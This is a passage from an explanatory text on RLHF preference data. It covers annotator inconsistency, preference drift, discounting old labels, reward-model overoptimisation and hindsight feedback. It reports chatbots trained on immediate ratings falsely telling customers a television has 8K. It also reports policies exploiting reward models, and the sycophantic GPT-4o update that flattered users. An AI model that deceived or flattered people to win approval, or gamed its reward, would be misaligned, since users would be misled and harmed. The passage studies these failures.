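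The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. People scored the second prompt 23 points higher on average, as the researchers expected, but anyone who scored it at least 15 points higher counts as inconsistent in the table. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. More than two-fifths of the 240 "inconsistencies" are therefore judgements that the researchers call consistent elsewhere.

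The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. If 547 pairs differ by less than 15 points, the other 136 must differ by more than 58 points on average, but the 44 most closely matched of them average only 35. An appendix reports an inconsistency rate of 54.9% for a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold. The median annotator's rate of 56.4% seems more likely to come from that pool than from the 683 pairs, so it only weakly supports the claim that a typical annotator gives conflicting scores more than half the time.

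The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts treated as equivalent provide better evidence. Of the 281 pairs of scores for these prompts, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to one of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the two reactor requests use different technical terms, so an annotator who doesn't know the physics could sincerely find one more alarming.

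### The 44 identical items

For the strictest comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM pairs in which the same person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. This left 44 pairs with score differences of 15 to 90 points, which they sorted into four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
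| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

They classified the pairs mainly by content. They could think of no preference that would lead someone to give an ordinary greeting both 10 and 100, so they called this a non-attitude. The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so they inferred that the annotator had judged it by a different standard each time. Another reply merely echoed the prompt but scored 47, which they attributed to confusion or inattention.

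We can't tell from the 44 pairs how often people score identical items differently, because the researchers selected only pairs with different scores. To calculate a rate, we would also need the number of identical items that people scored consistently. The sample is also small, and one person's three scores for a greeting can supply three of the pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are also interpretations. They report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. This result largely restates their rule, because they had reasoned from the start that such content gives people nothing to have a preference about. Moving the slider carelessly would also produce the same scores.

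The circumstances may also have differed more than the items did. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study, that PRISM participants scored up to four opening replies to each prompt together. The same greeting might look better beside a garbled reply than beside a warmer one. Participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the whole task, so the repeats were probably minutes apart. They had little time to change their minds, but they may have become bored.

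Another reason for caution in applying these results to reward models is that Bradley–Terry training uses only which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. If someone scored every reply 40 points lower in a later conversation, none of those preferences would change. The 44 pairs show that absolute scores can be unstable, but we would need repeated comparisons to find out whether people also reverse their choices.

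### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Since PluriHarms has no repeated items, they needed another measure of inconsistency. Three language models assigned the prompts to themes such as child harm and privacy. For each person, and each theme in which that person had scored at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated:

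inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that person's scores drawn at random

If the ratio is close to 1, the person's scores vary as much within a theme as they would across a random set of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. People with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than people above it, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements.

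But the ratio doesn't measure whether anyone would repeat a judgement. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to plainly harmful, so one theme can contain both mild and severe requests. Suppose two people score five requests on a theme, from mildest to most severe. One gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the other gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100. The first person's scores have far higher variance, but each person might repeat their own scores exactly next week.

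The second person also has little room to vary, because the scale stops at 100. High scores may therefore cause low ratios, which would produce the same correlation even if consistency had no effect on how strict people are. Dividing by each person's own expected variance helps with people who use only a narrow part of the scale, but not with those whose scores pile up at 100 for serious themes and spread out for the rest.

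To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, using a threshold of 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the half with lower ratios changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios changed it for 11.

These counts do not clearly support the published 18.6%. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, removing the less consistent half flipped 11.3% of verdicts. Adding the 11 flips from the opposite test gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but that total combines the effects of removing two different groups. The paper does not explain how 18.6% was calculated.

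Some verdicts would flip even if every annotator always repeated their own judgements, because one half of the annotators is stricter than the other. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove a real difference of opinion from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so developers could not use them to screen annotators in advance.

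### Repeating the same choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test. People compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair used personal memories. Ten of the people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Agreement |
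|---|---|---|
| One response much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| One response slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The questions and memories were these people's own, so they were well placed to have a preference, but about a third of their choices changed when they judged again. The scale included "about the same", so some people may have changed to a tie rather than to the opposite preference.

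We can estimate p from this agreement if we ignore ties and assume that each person chooses the response they lean towards with probability p each time. As with the Paris answers, the chance of two matching choices is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Under these assumptions, even a perfect reward model could predict only about 80% of individual choices. For choices first marked "much better", the limit is about 85%. The study's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of such choices, so part of its error may come from variation in the judgements.

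Seventy-five comparisons are too few for a precise estimate. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 79% for overall agreement, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same ten people gave repeated answers. Strong preferences were more stable than weak ones, as expected, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

The result still affects how we interpret disagreement between annotators. If people often disagree with themselves, developers can't assume that every disagreement between two people reflects a difference in taste. The tasks are too different, though, to compare this result directly with the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's contractors.

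In a larger check within a single session, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants, who each talked to four chatbots and then scored and ranked them. In 1,855 trials, the chatbot with the highest score was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Because people answered the same question in two forms, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, the mismatches could come from the change of form or from ordinary wavering.

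Their general views seemed steadier. Kirk and colleagues showed people a description of desirable AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is an easier test than repeating a choice, because people only had to approve their own words, not produce the same answer again. But the two findings are compatible, because a person can consistently want balanced answers and still change their mind about whether a particular reply is balanced or evasive.

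### When averaging works

One reply to these findings is that wavering is just noise. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for noise, and developers can add terms for each annotator's reliability or each item's difficulty, or collect more judgements and average them.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. Completely random answers need not reverse the result either. Suppose 40% of annotators have no view and choose at random, while 90% of the rest prefer A to B. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. The score gap falls from 2.20 to about 1.05, but A still ranks first, and a reward model would learn this ranking with enough labels.

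Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how much averaging helps. They had people score pairs of chatbot responses and calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from differences between the responses. For written responses, reliability was 0.24 with one rater and 0.74 with the average of about nine. This matches the standard formula for the reliability of k raters, where ρ is the reliability of one:

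reliability of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single label, so its reward model could average only over similar prompts.

Averaging scores reduces only the errors that are independent. We can write a score as q + b + e, where q is the person's underlying judgement, b is an effect of the wording or circumstances that everyone shares, and e is an independent error. If e has a standard deviation of 25 points, averaging 100 scores reduces it to 2.5, but a b of 10 points stays at 10 however many people answer.

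Two of the PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent illustrate the difference. For a pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences almost cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, 24.2% of people did so, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two requests really are equivalent, the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and asking more people would only measure that shift more precisely.

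Broukhim and colleagues found a similar limit when they presented the same responses as text to one group and as speech to another. Averages within each group were fairly reliable, but the two groups preferred the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only the clearer preferences, so some of the disagreement came from responses that people rated almost equally. Still, reliable average judgements of written answers may poorly predict which answers people would rather hear.

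They also found that people gave slightly higher scores to whichever response came second. Developers can cancel this effect by randomising the order, so that each response benefits equally often. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, does this. Its researchers also repeatedly divided their data into random halves and found correlations of 0.966 and 0.975 between the preferences estimated from each half. This shows that the averages are reproducible under the same conditions, but it can't reveal an effect of the instructions or wording, because both halves would share it.

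A richer noise model has the same limitation. It can correct for order if the dataset records which response came first. But if everyone sees only one wording, the model can't separate q from b, since raising one and lowering the other by the same amount predicts the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues object to the noise-model reply because their four categories call for different treatment. For example, they would exclude or downweight non-attitudes but improve the question where people construct their preferences, and adding parameters to a single noise model would blur that distinction. They also argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms is associated with permissive judgements, so it is not symmetric noise. Given the problems with their ratio, the shift between the two reactor requests is better evidence that errors can lean in one direction.

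Developers could measure both kinds of error at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers could repeat some items with identical wording to measure how much people waver, and reword others to measure how much the wording matters.

Annotators could repeat every judgement exactly on a retest and still interpret the criterion differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the reward model would be learning from judgements of two different qualities.

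## What happens when preferences change after the data are collected?

A preference dataset can go out of date in two ways. People may start to prefer different responses, which is called preference drift. Or the policy may start to produce responses unlike the ones annotators judged, so the reward model has to score kinds of text that its training data didn't cover.

Developers should give old labels less weight if people have changed their minds, because those labels are now misleading. If only the responses have changed, the old labels are still correct and it is better to keep them.

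### Repeated choices about kidney patients

To measure preference drift, researchers need the same people to judge the same items on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, years of life a transplant would add, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

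Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts so that people would not remember these pairs. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

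For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often people departed from their own most common answer. The average ranged from about 6% to about 20%, and was higher for pairs in which each patient had several facts in their favour. A rate of 20% is a lot of wavering, because someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from their most common answer only about 34% of the time on average.

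This figure measures more than drift, because it includes people who changed their answer within a single 22-minute session. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just random noise, since people changed their answers more often when the pair was difficult, when they weighed many facts and when they took longer to decide. But noise would also produce more changes on difficult pairs, because under the Bradley–Terry model a choice between two patients with nearly equal scores is close to a coin toss.

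A second analysis gives better evidence of drift. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart. Wavering alone would reduce agreement equally however much time had passed, as in Converse's interviews, so some participants probably did change how they decided. However, the correlation between time and agreement was weak, at −0.12.

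Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many facts in much the same way |
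| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts and kept changing their importance |

A median split always puts half the people on the unstable side, so we can't use the group sizes to estimate how common instability is. The sizes do show that the two kinds of instability usually occurred together.

To find out how changing preferences affect a reward model, Keswani and colleagues trained a small Bradley–Terry network for each person on 80% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of everyone's choices pooled together. The gap for GPT-2 was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

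These gaps may have nothing to do with old data, because a person who contradicts themselves within one session is hard to predict at any time. A more direct test is to train on one session and predict later ones. When the researchers trained on the first, third or fourth session, error for the least stable group rose with the number of choices since training. When they trained on the second, the rise narrowly missed statistical significance.

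The increases were small. If the appendix's regression uses the natural logarithm, a tenfold increase in the number of choices since training added about 3 percentage points of error after the first session and about 5 after the fourth. In the same regression, error also rose for the most stable group after three of the four training sessions, so the problem was not limited to people with less stable preferences.

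The cause of the changes is also unclear. People who came to rely on one or two facts may have been tired, which would make their earlier choices a better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Both explanations fit the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues want developers to collect people's reasons as well.

The study lasted little more than a week, and its participants were lay people deciding about imaginary patients. Doctors might decide differently, and preferences might change more over several years.

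### Stricter standards on Chatbot Arena

Evidence over a longer period comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Because the models were fixed, any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

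Voters became harder to please without changing which model they favoured. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both years, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place.

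Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold. A voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below the minimum quality they consider acceptable. Suppose two answers have qualities of 5 and 6. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second answer, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, although the two voters agree that the second is better.

Bradley–Terry reward models learn only from the order of two responses, so their labels remain valid if people's standards change but that order does not. Labels that judge one response at a time can become outdated under the same change, since an answer that passed in 2023 might fail in 2024. Such changes also weaken the case for numerical ratings, which recover expected utility only if they equal people's utilities.

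Developers may be able to correct for such a change. The rise was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues estimated it from other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's own results. This reduced the average trend in their test from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could do something similar by including the same few responses in every batch of ratings and measuring how their scores change.

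The rise also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, but they identified voters by internet address, which several people can share. Their data also lacked the prompt text. They adjusted for language, content and several measures of difficulty, but the prompts could have become more demanding in ways these measures missed. A steady win rate for the stronger model could also hide opposite changes in taste, for instance if some voters came to want shorter answers and others longer ones.

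### Giving old judgements less weight

If people do reverse their choices, a simple response is to give older comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this idea to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They assume that a response's score can change over time, and estimate its present score with the following loss, summed over all the comparisons:

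loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T))

Here T is the present, t is the time step when the person made the choice, and γ is between 0 and 1. As in ordinary DPO, Son and colleagues then replace each score with an expression based on the policy's probabilities.

The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, a value the researchers often used, the weight halves about every 14 steps, and a comparison 99 steps older than the newest has a weight of 0.006. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary one. The method estimates only current preferences, so it does not describe how they changed or predict how they will change.

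The right value of γ depends on how much preferences have changed. For a simplified kind of policy, Son and colleagues prove a limit on the error when γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where B is an upper bound on the total drift and d is the number of features that describe a response. A larger B gives a smaller γ, so older judgements count for less. The proof assumes B is known, but a developer would usually have to guess it.

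To test the method, Son and colleagues created datasets with artificial drift over 100 time steps. One used survey questions about global issues, with labels that followed American opinion for the first third of the steps, then moved gradually towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Another took its labels from one reward model up to a certain step and from a different one afterwards. A third switched from helpfulness scores to safety scores, either suddenly or gradually.

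The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these datasets and checked how often it predicted the newest preferences. On the survey data, the discounted method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. After sudden switches, its advantage was up to 20 percentage points. The advantage was greatest when most labels had reversed and the switch came late, because ordinary DPO then trained the model mostly on outdated labels. Without drift, the two methods did equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

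These results probably overstate what a developer could achieve. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. They also treated the newest labels as correct in every test. The experiments therefore show that discounting recovers the newest preferences, but not whether those preferences are a better guide than the old ones. In the survey data, the labels switched from one country's opinions to another's, so nobody changed their mind.

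### Changed minds or a careless batch?

Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons of responses A and B in January and another 100 in June. A wins 80% of the January comparisons but 30% of the June ones. Which response the reward model scores higher depends on how much weight the developer gives the January comparisons.

| Weight on January | A's share of the total | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
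| Full | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| Half | 46.7% | −0.13 |
| None | 30.0% | −0.85 |

A comes first when both batches have full weight. If January's weight is halved, January contributes 40 votes for A out of 50, and June still contributes 30 out of 100. A's share is then 70 out of 150, or 46.7%, and B comes first. The order changes when the weight on January falls below two thirds.

If people really changed their minds between January and June, discounting the January judgements corrects the ranking, but it still understates how strongly people now prefer B because those judgements retain half their influence.

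Suppose instead that nobody changed their mind, but in June the website always displayed B first and five in eight annotators clicked the first response without reading either. The rest chose A 80% of the time, so A won 30% of the June comparisons. Pooling the batches would keep A in first place, while discounting January would put B first because of the careless clicks.

This happens only if the careless clicks favour one response. If everyone in June had clicked at random, A would have won about half of June's comparisons. With January's comparisons at half weight, A would have won 60% of the total and still come first.

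The dates, counts and scores are the same whether people changed their minds or clicked carelessly, so the developer can't distinguish the two explanations by changing γ. More informative labels could help distinguish them. For example, the developer could include in the June batch some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct date and an incorrect one. If annotators often chose the incorrect date, carelessness would be the likely explanation.

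The developer could also ask the January annotators to judge the pair again. If many now choose B, they have probably changed their minds. If they still choose A and the June annotators were careful, the two groups may have different needs or tastes, as when the share of experts in the disk example fell from 60% to 45%.

Keswani and colleagues similarly consider reweighting appropriate for legitimate changes of mind and noise-robust training more suitable for random answers, but they note that existing methods don't distinguish between the two. Even when people have clearly changed their minds, developers have to decide which period's preferences should count.

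### When only some preferences change

Discounting also loses useful information when preferences do drift, because it reduces the weight of every old judgement. Someone who starts to want shorter answers probably still wants accurate ones, so their old choices about accuracy remain useful. With γ at 0.95 and 100 batches of equal size, a discounted average over all the batches is about as precise as an average over 39 batches at full weight. Son and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when preferences stayed the same, perhaps because they had plenty of data. A developer with only a few judgements from each user could lose more accuracy.

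In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose a more selective approach. Their system chooses one of several AI responses for a user and learns from the user's score. It also tracks its uncertainty about different combinations of features, such as a response's length and formality. In a standard system of this kind, uncertainty can only fall as evidence accumulates, so once the system has learned that a user likes long answers, it rarely tests whether that is still true.

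If PEARL's prediction for a user is wrong by more than its average recent error for that user, it again becomes less certain about the combination of features involved in the mistake. It then tries more responses that would test those features, while its confidence about other features stays the same.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on the PRISM dataset with simulated changes in preference. When the changes were moderate, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that kept learning but always chose its best guess. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget all old data evenly. Systems that stopped learning before the change did worse than choosing responses at random.

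A careless score can trigger the same reaction as a real change in taste, since both cause a surprising error. The harm is probably smaller than in the June example, because PEARL first seeks more feedback on the same features. But the approach needs continuous feedback from users the system can recognise, which a fixed set of anonymous comparisons can't provide.

### When the policy's responses change

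A reward model can become unreliable even if nobody's preferences change, because reinforcement learning moves the policy's responses further from the ones that annotators judged. The policy may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that the reward score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. This is called overoptimisation.

In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this problem. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts as training progressed, and found that the reward model's scores for the two grew closer until most pairs had nearly equal scores. They conclude that the reward model had lost some of its ability to tell responses apart. That is plausible, but the policy's responses may also have become more alike, in which case their scores should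 be closer.

One remedy is iterated RLHF, which repeats the whole process with comparisons of the latest policy's responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds. In each round, a large "gold" reward model, rather than people, labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Far smaller reward models trained the policy, and the researchers used the gold model's scores to check whether the policy was really improving.

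After one round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy's KL divergence from its starting model exceeded about 200, but after four rounds it remained positive at similar divergences. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also compared three ways to handle old labels. Keeping all the comparisons worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds. Part of the advantage probably came from having more data, since by the fourth round the full set was four times as large as the newest batch. But the sample, which was no larger than the newest batch, also did slightly better than the newest labels alone. This suggests that old comparisons helped even when they didn't increase the amount of data.

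The old comparisons remained useful because the gold model's standards stayed the same. Real annotators' standards might change between rounds, as the policy's responses do. Developers who then discounted the old comparisons would lose information about the kinds of response the policy used to write, but keeping those comparisons at full weight would also preserve outdated preferences.

Restarting the policy from its original version in each round gave the most reliable results. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. A new reward model may therefore not be enough to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an old one.

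Collecting new labels every round is expensive, so Dou and colleagues tried to adapt the reward model without them. Their method, MetaRM, first temporarily adjusts the reward model to widen the score gaps between the policy's new responses. It then uses the adjusted model to calculate an update from the old preference pairs, and applies that update to the original model. Old pairs have more influence if learning from them also helps separate the new responses.

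In MetaRM's helpfulness test, people compared the trained policy's answers with those of the model it started from. The policy won 44% of comparisons after one round, 65% after two, 69% after three and 65% after four. The rest were ties or losses. The gains are encouraging, but the test used only 100 prompts. Nobody labels the new responses during training, so MetaRM can widen the gap between two responses' scores without any direct check that the better response has the higher score.

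### What a new round of labels adds

New comparisons cover the policy's current responses, and those made by people also reflect current opinion. But if the annotators and instructions stay the same, the new comparisons leave out the same context as the old ones.

In the disk example, the first reward model ranked B, the command with an explanation, above A, the command alone, because of comparisons with C, the tour of the menus. If the developers trained a policy on those scores with β at 0.1, starting from equal chances of each answer, the optimal policy would give B about 96% of the time, A about 4% and C almost never.

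The developers now collect a second round of comparisons from this policy and train a new reward model on that round alone. The policy now rarely produces C, so the result depends on the comparisons between A and B. Six in ten annotators are still experts, and A wins 60% of these comparisons. The new reward model therefore ranks A first, and the retrained policy will mostly give the bare command, which is useless to beginners.

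Nobody has changed their mind, and every label is recent and sincere. Keeping the comparisons from the first round might preserve B's lead, but only because they happen to include C. Neither dataset records whether the person asking is an expert.

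## What is lost when people judge a response before they know its consequences?

An annotator judging a piece of advice usually can't see what happens to someone who follows it. The value of advice about which television to buy or whether to change jobs depends mostly on later events, so the annotator has to guess them. Immediate feedback is a judgement that includes such a guess, while hindsight feedback is a judgement made after learning the consequences or seeing a simulation of them.

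Annotators who judge a response before its consequences are known have to guess them, and the response itself can influence that guess. A policy can therefore earn a higher score by giving advice that leads to better results, or by making the annotator expect better results. Training rewards both because the score is the same either way.

### A television without the promised feature

In an example from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the store's chatbot could see the product details. Television A had 8K and cost $1,860, and C had 8K and cost $1,438. B cost $1,010, but the details didn't specify its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the customer chose it.

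Suppose B turns out not to have 8K and the customer can't return it. Suppose also that an 8K television is worth $2,000 to this customer and any other television is worth nothing.

| Advice | Gain the customer expects | Gain the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| B has 8K and is the cheapest | $990 | −$1,010 |
| C is the cheapest with 8K | $562 | $562 |

The false answer looks $428 better when the customer rates the advice straight away, but after delivery the honest answer is $1,572 better. This is not preference drift, because the customer wanted the same thing throughout.

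Television C is already the best suitable one in the store, so a chatbot that honestly recommends it can't earn a higher immediate rating by finding a better product. It can only raise the rating by making the customer expect more than they will get.

### Why hindsight might help

Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of a response's utility. The foresight value is the utility a person expects after the conversation, given what they then believe. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a separate model of the world, which can predict what happens without access to the conversation.

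The chatbot's claims still affect which television the customer buys, but not the world model's prediction of whether that television has 8K. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the policy has no incentive to distort the facts, even if the world model is inaccurate or is the policy's own.

They also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. Suppose that rewards arrive in steps, that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and that the best and worst possible rewards in a step differ by R. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in utility between two responses is wrong by at most:

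γ^(N + 1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only the consequences that come after the rater stops watching, not errors in a simulation, so the claim about inaccurate world models depends on the argument above and on experiments.

### Training chatbots on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants or online courses. In each shopping scenario, the chatbot had access to the prices and eight features of three products, though some features were unspecified. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 simulated the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided whether to buy anything, and picked the store with the more satisfactory service.

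With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the stores before learning how its decisions had turned out. With partial hindsight, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product it bought had the required feature. With oracle hindsight, it received all the information.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice and trained two smaller Llama models on them, using both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a separate reward model.

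Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In the television example, C scores 1 and A scores 0.77. The table gives the shopping results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
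|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

After PPO on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction was almost at the top of the scale. Yet at least 71% of customers must have bought an unsuitable product, because no purchase can score below −1. Partial hindsight made average utility positive, though still low. With oracle hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together during training.

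The researchers also tested versions of Llama 3 trained on the shopping task on unrelated questions. On a group of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 before the training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback. The model trained on hindsight feedback may therefore have learned something that also applies outside shopping.

### Two hundred human shoppers

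Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained with DPO. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half one trained on partial hindsight. Each person was given one shopping task with a set requirement. They asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

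| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' ratings before the outcome were nearly equal, and the difference of 0.05 is well within what chance could produce in groups of this size. A developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with utility.

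The experiment favoured hindsight in some respects. The missing information was a single fact that the developers already had, so they could instead have shown the product details to the rater or checked the chatbot's claims automatically. The study doesn't compare hindsight with these simpler remedies. Participants spent none of their own money, and there were only ten scenarios.

The training labels came from a language model, so the researchers compared its choices with people's in another ten scenarios. It chose the same store as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten choices about 5% of the time.

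### What a simulator can replace

Developers who simulate the consequences of a response don't have to wait for real ones or expose people to bad advice. This matters outside shopping too. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites evidence that people report following AI advice on health, careers and relationships.

Simple cases may not need an accurate simulator. When Liang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter chatbot simulate the outcomes of its own advice, PPO still produced a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator. But predicting whether a product has a listed feature is much easier than predicting whether someone will be happier in a new job.

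In harder cases, the policy could exploit the simulator's mistakes without distorting any facts about the outcome. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a herbal supplement cures insomnia. The chatbot can't change this prediction by praising the supplement, so the argument for hindsight holds. But the chatbot can recommend the supplement more often, and each simulated customer who takes it will sleep well and give a high rating. If human raters also believe the supplement works, replacing their guesses with the simulator's prediction doesn't correct the error. Such shared errors are likely where a language model has learned a popular misconception from human writing.

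The usefulness of hindsight also depends on what the rater learns. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two products had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. That dishwasher had adjustable racks, so a rater with partial hindsight would not have learned that the customer could have saved $180. A rater with oracle hindsight could have learned this, but outside an experiment nobody knows the result of every option a person turned down.

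### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, showed how immediate approval can mislead a developer at a much larger scale. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, or prone to pleasing or agreeing with users when they needed an honest answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

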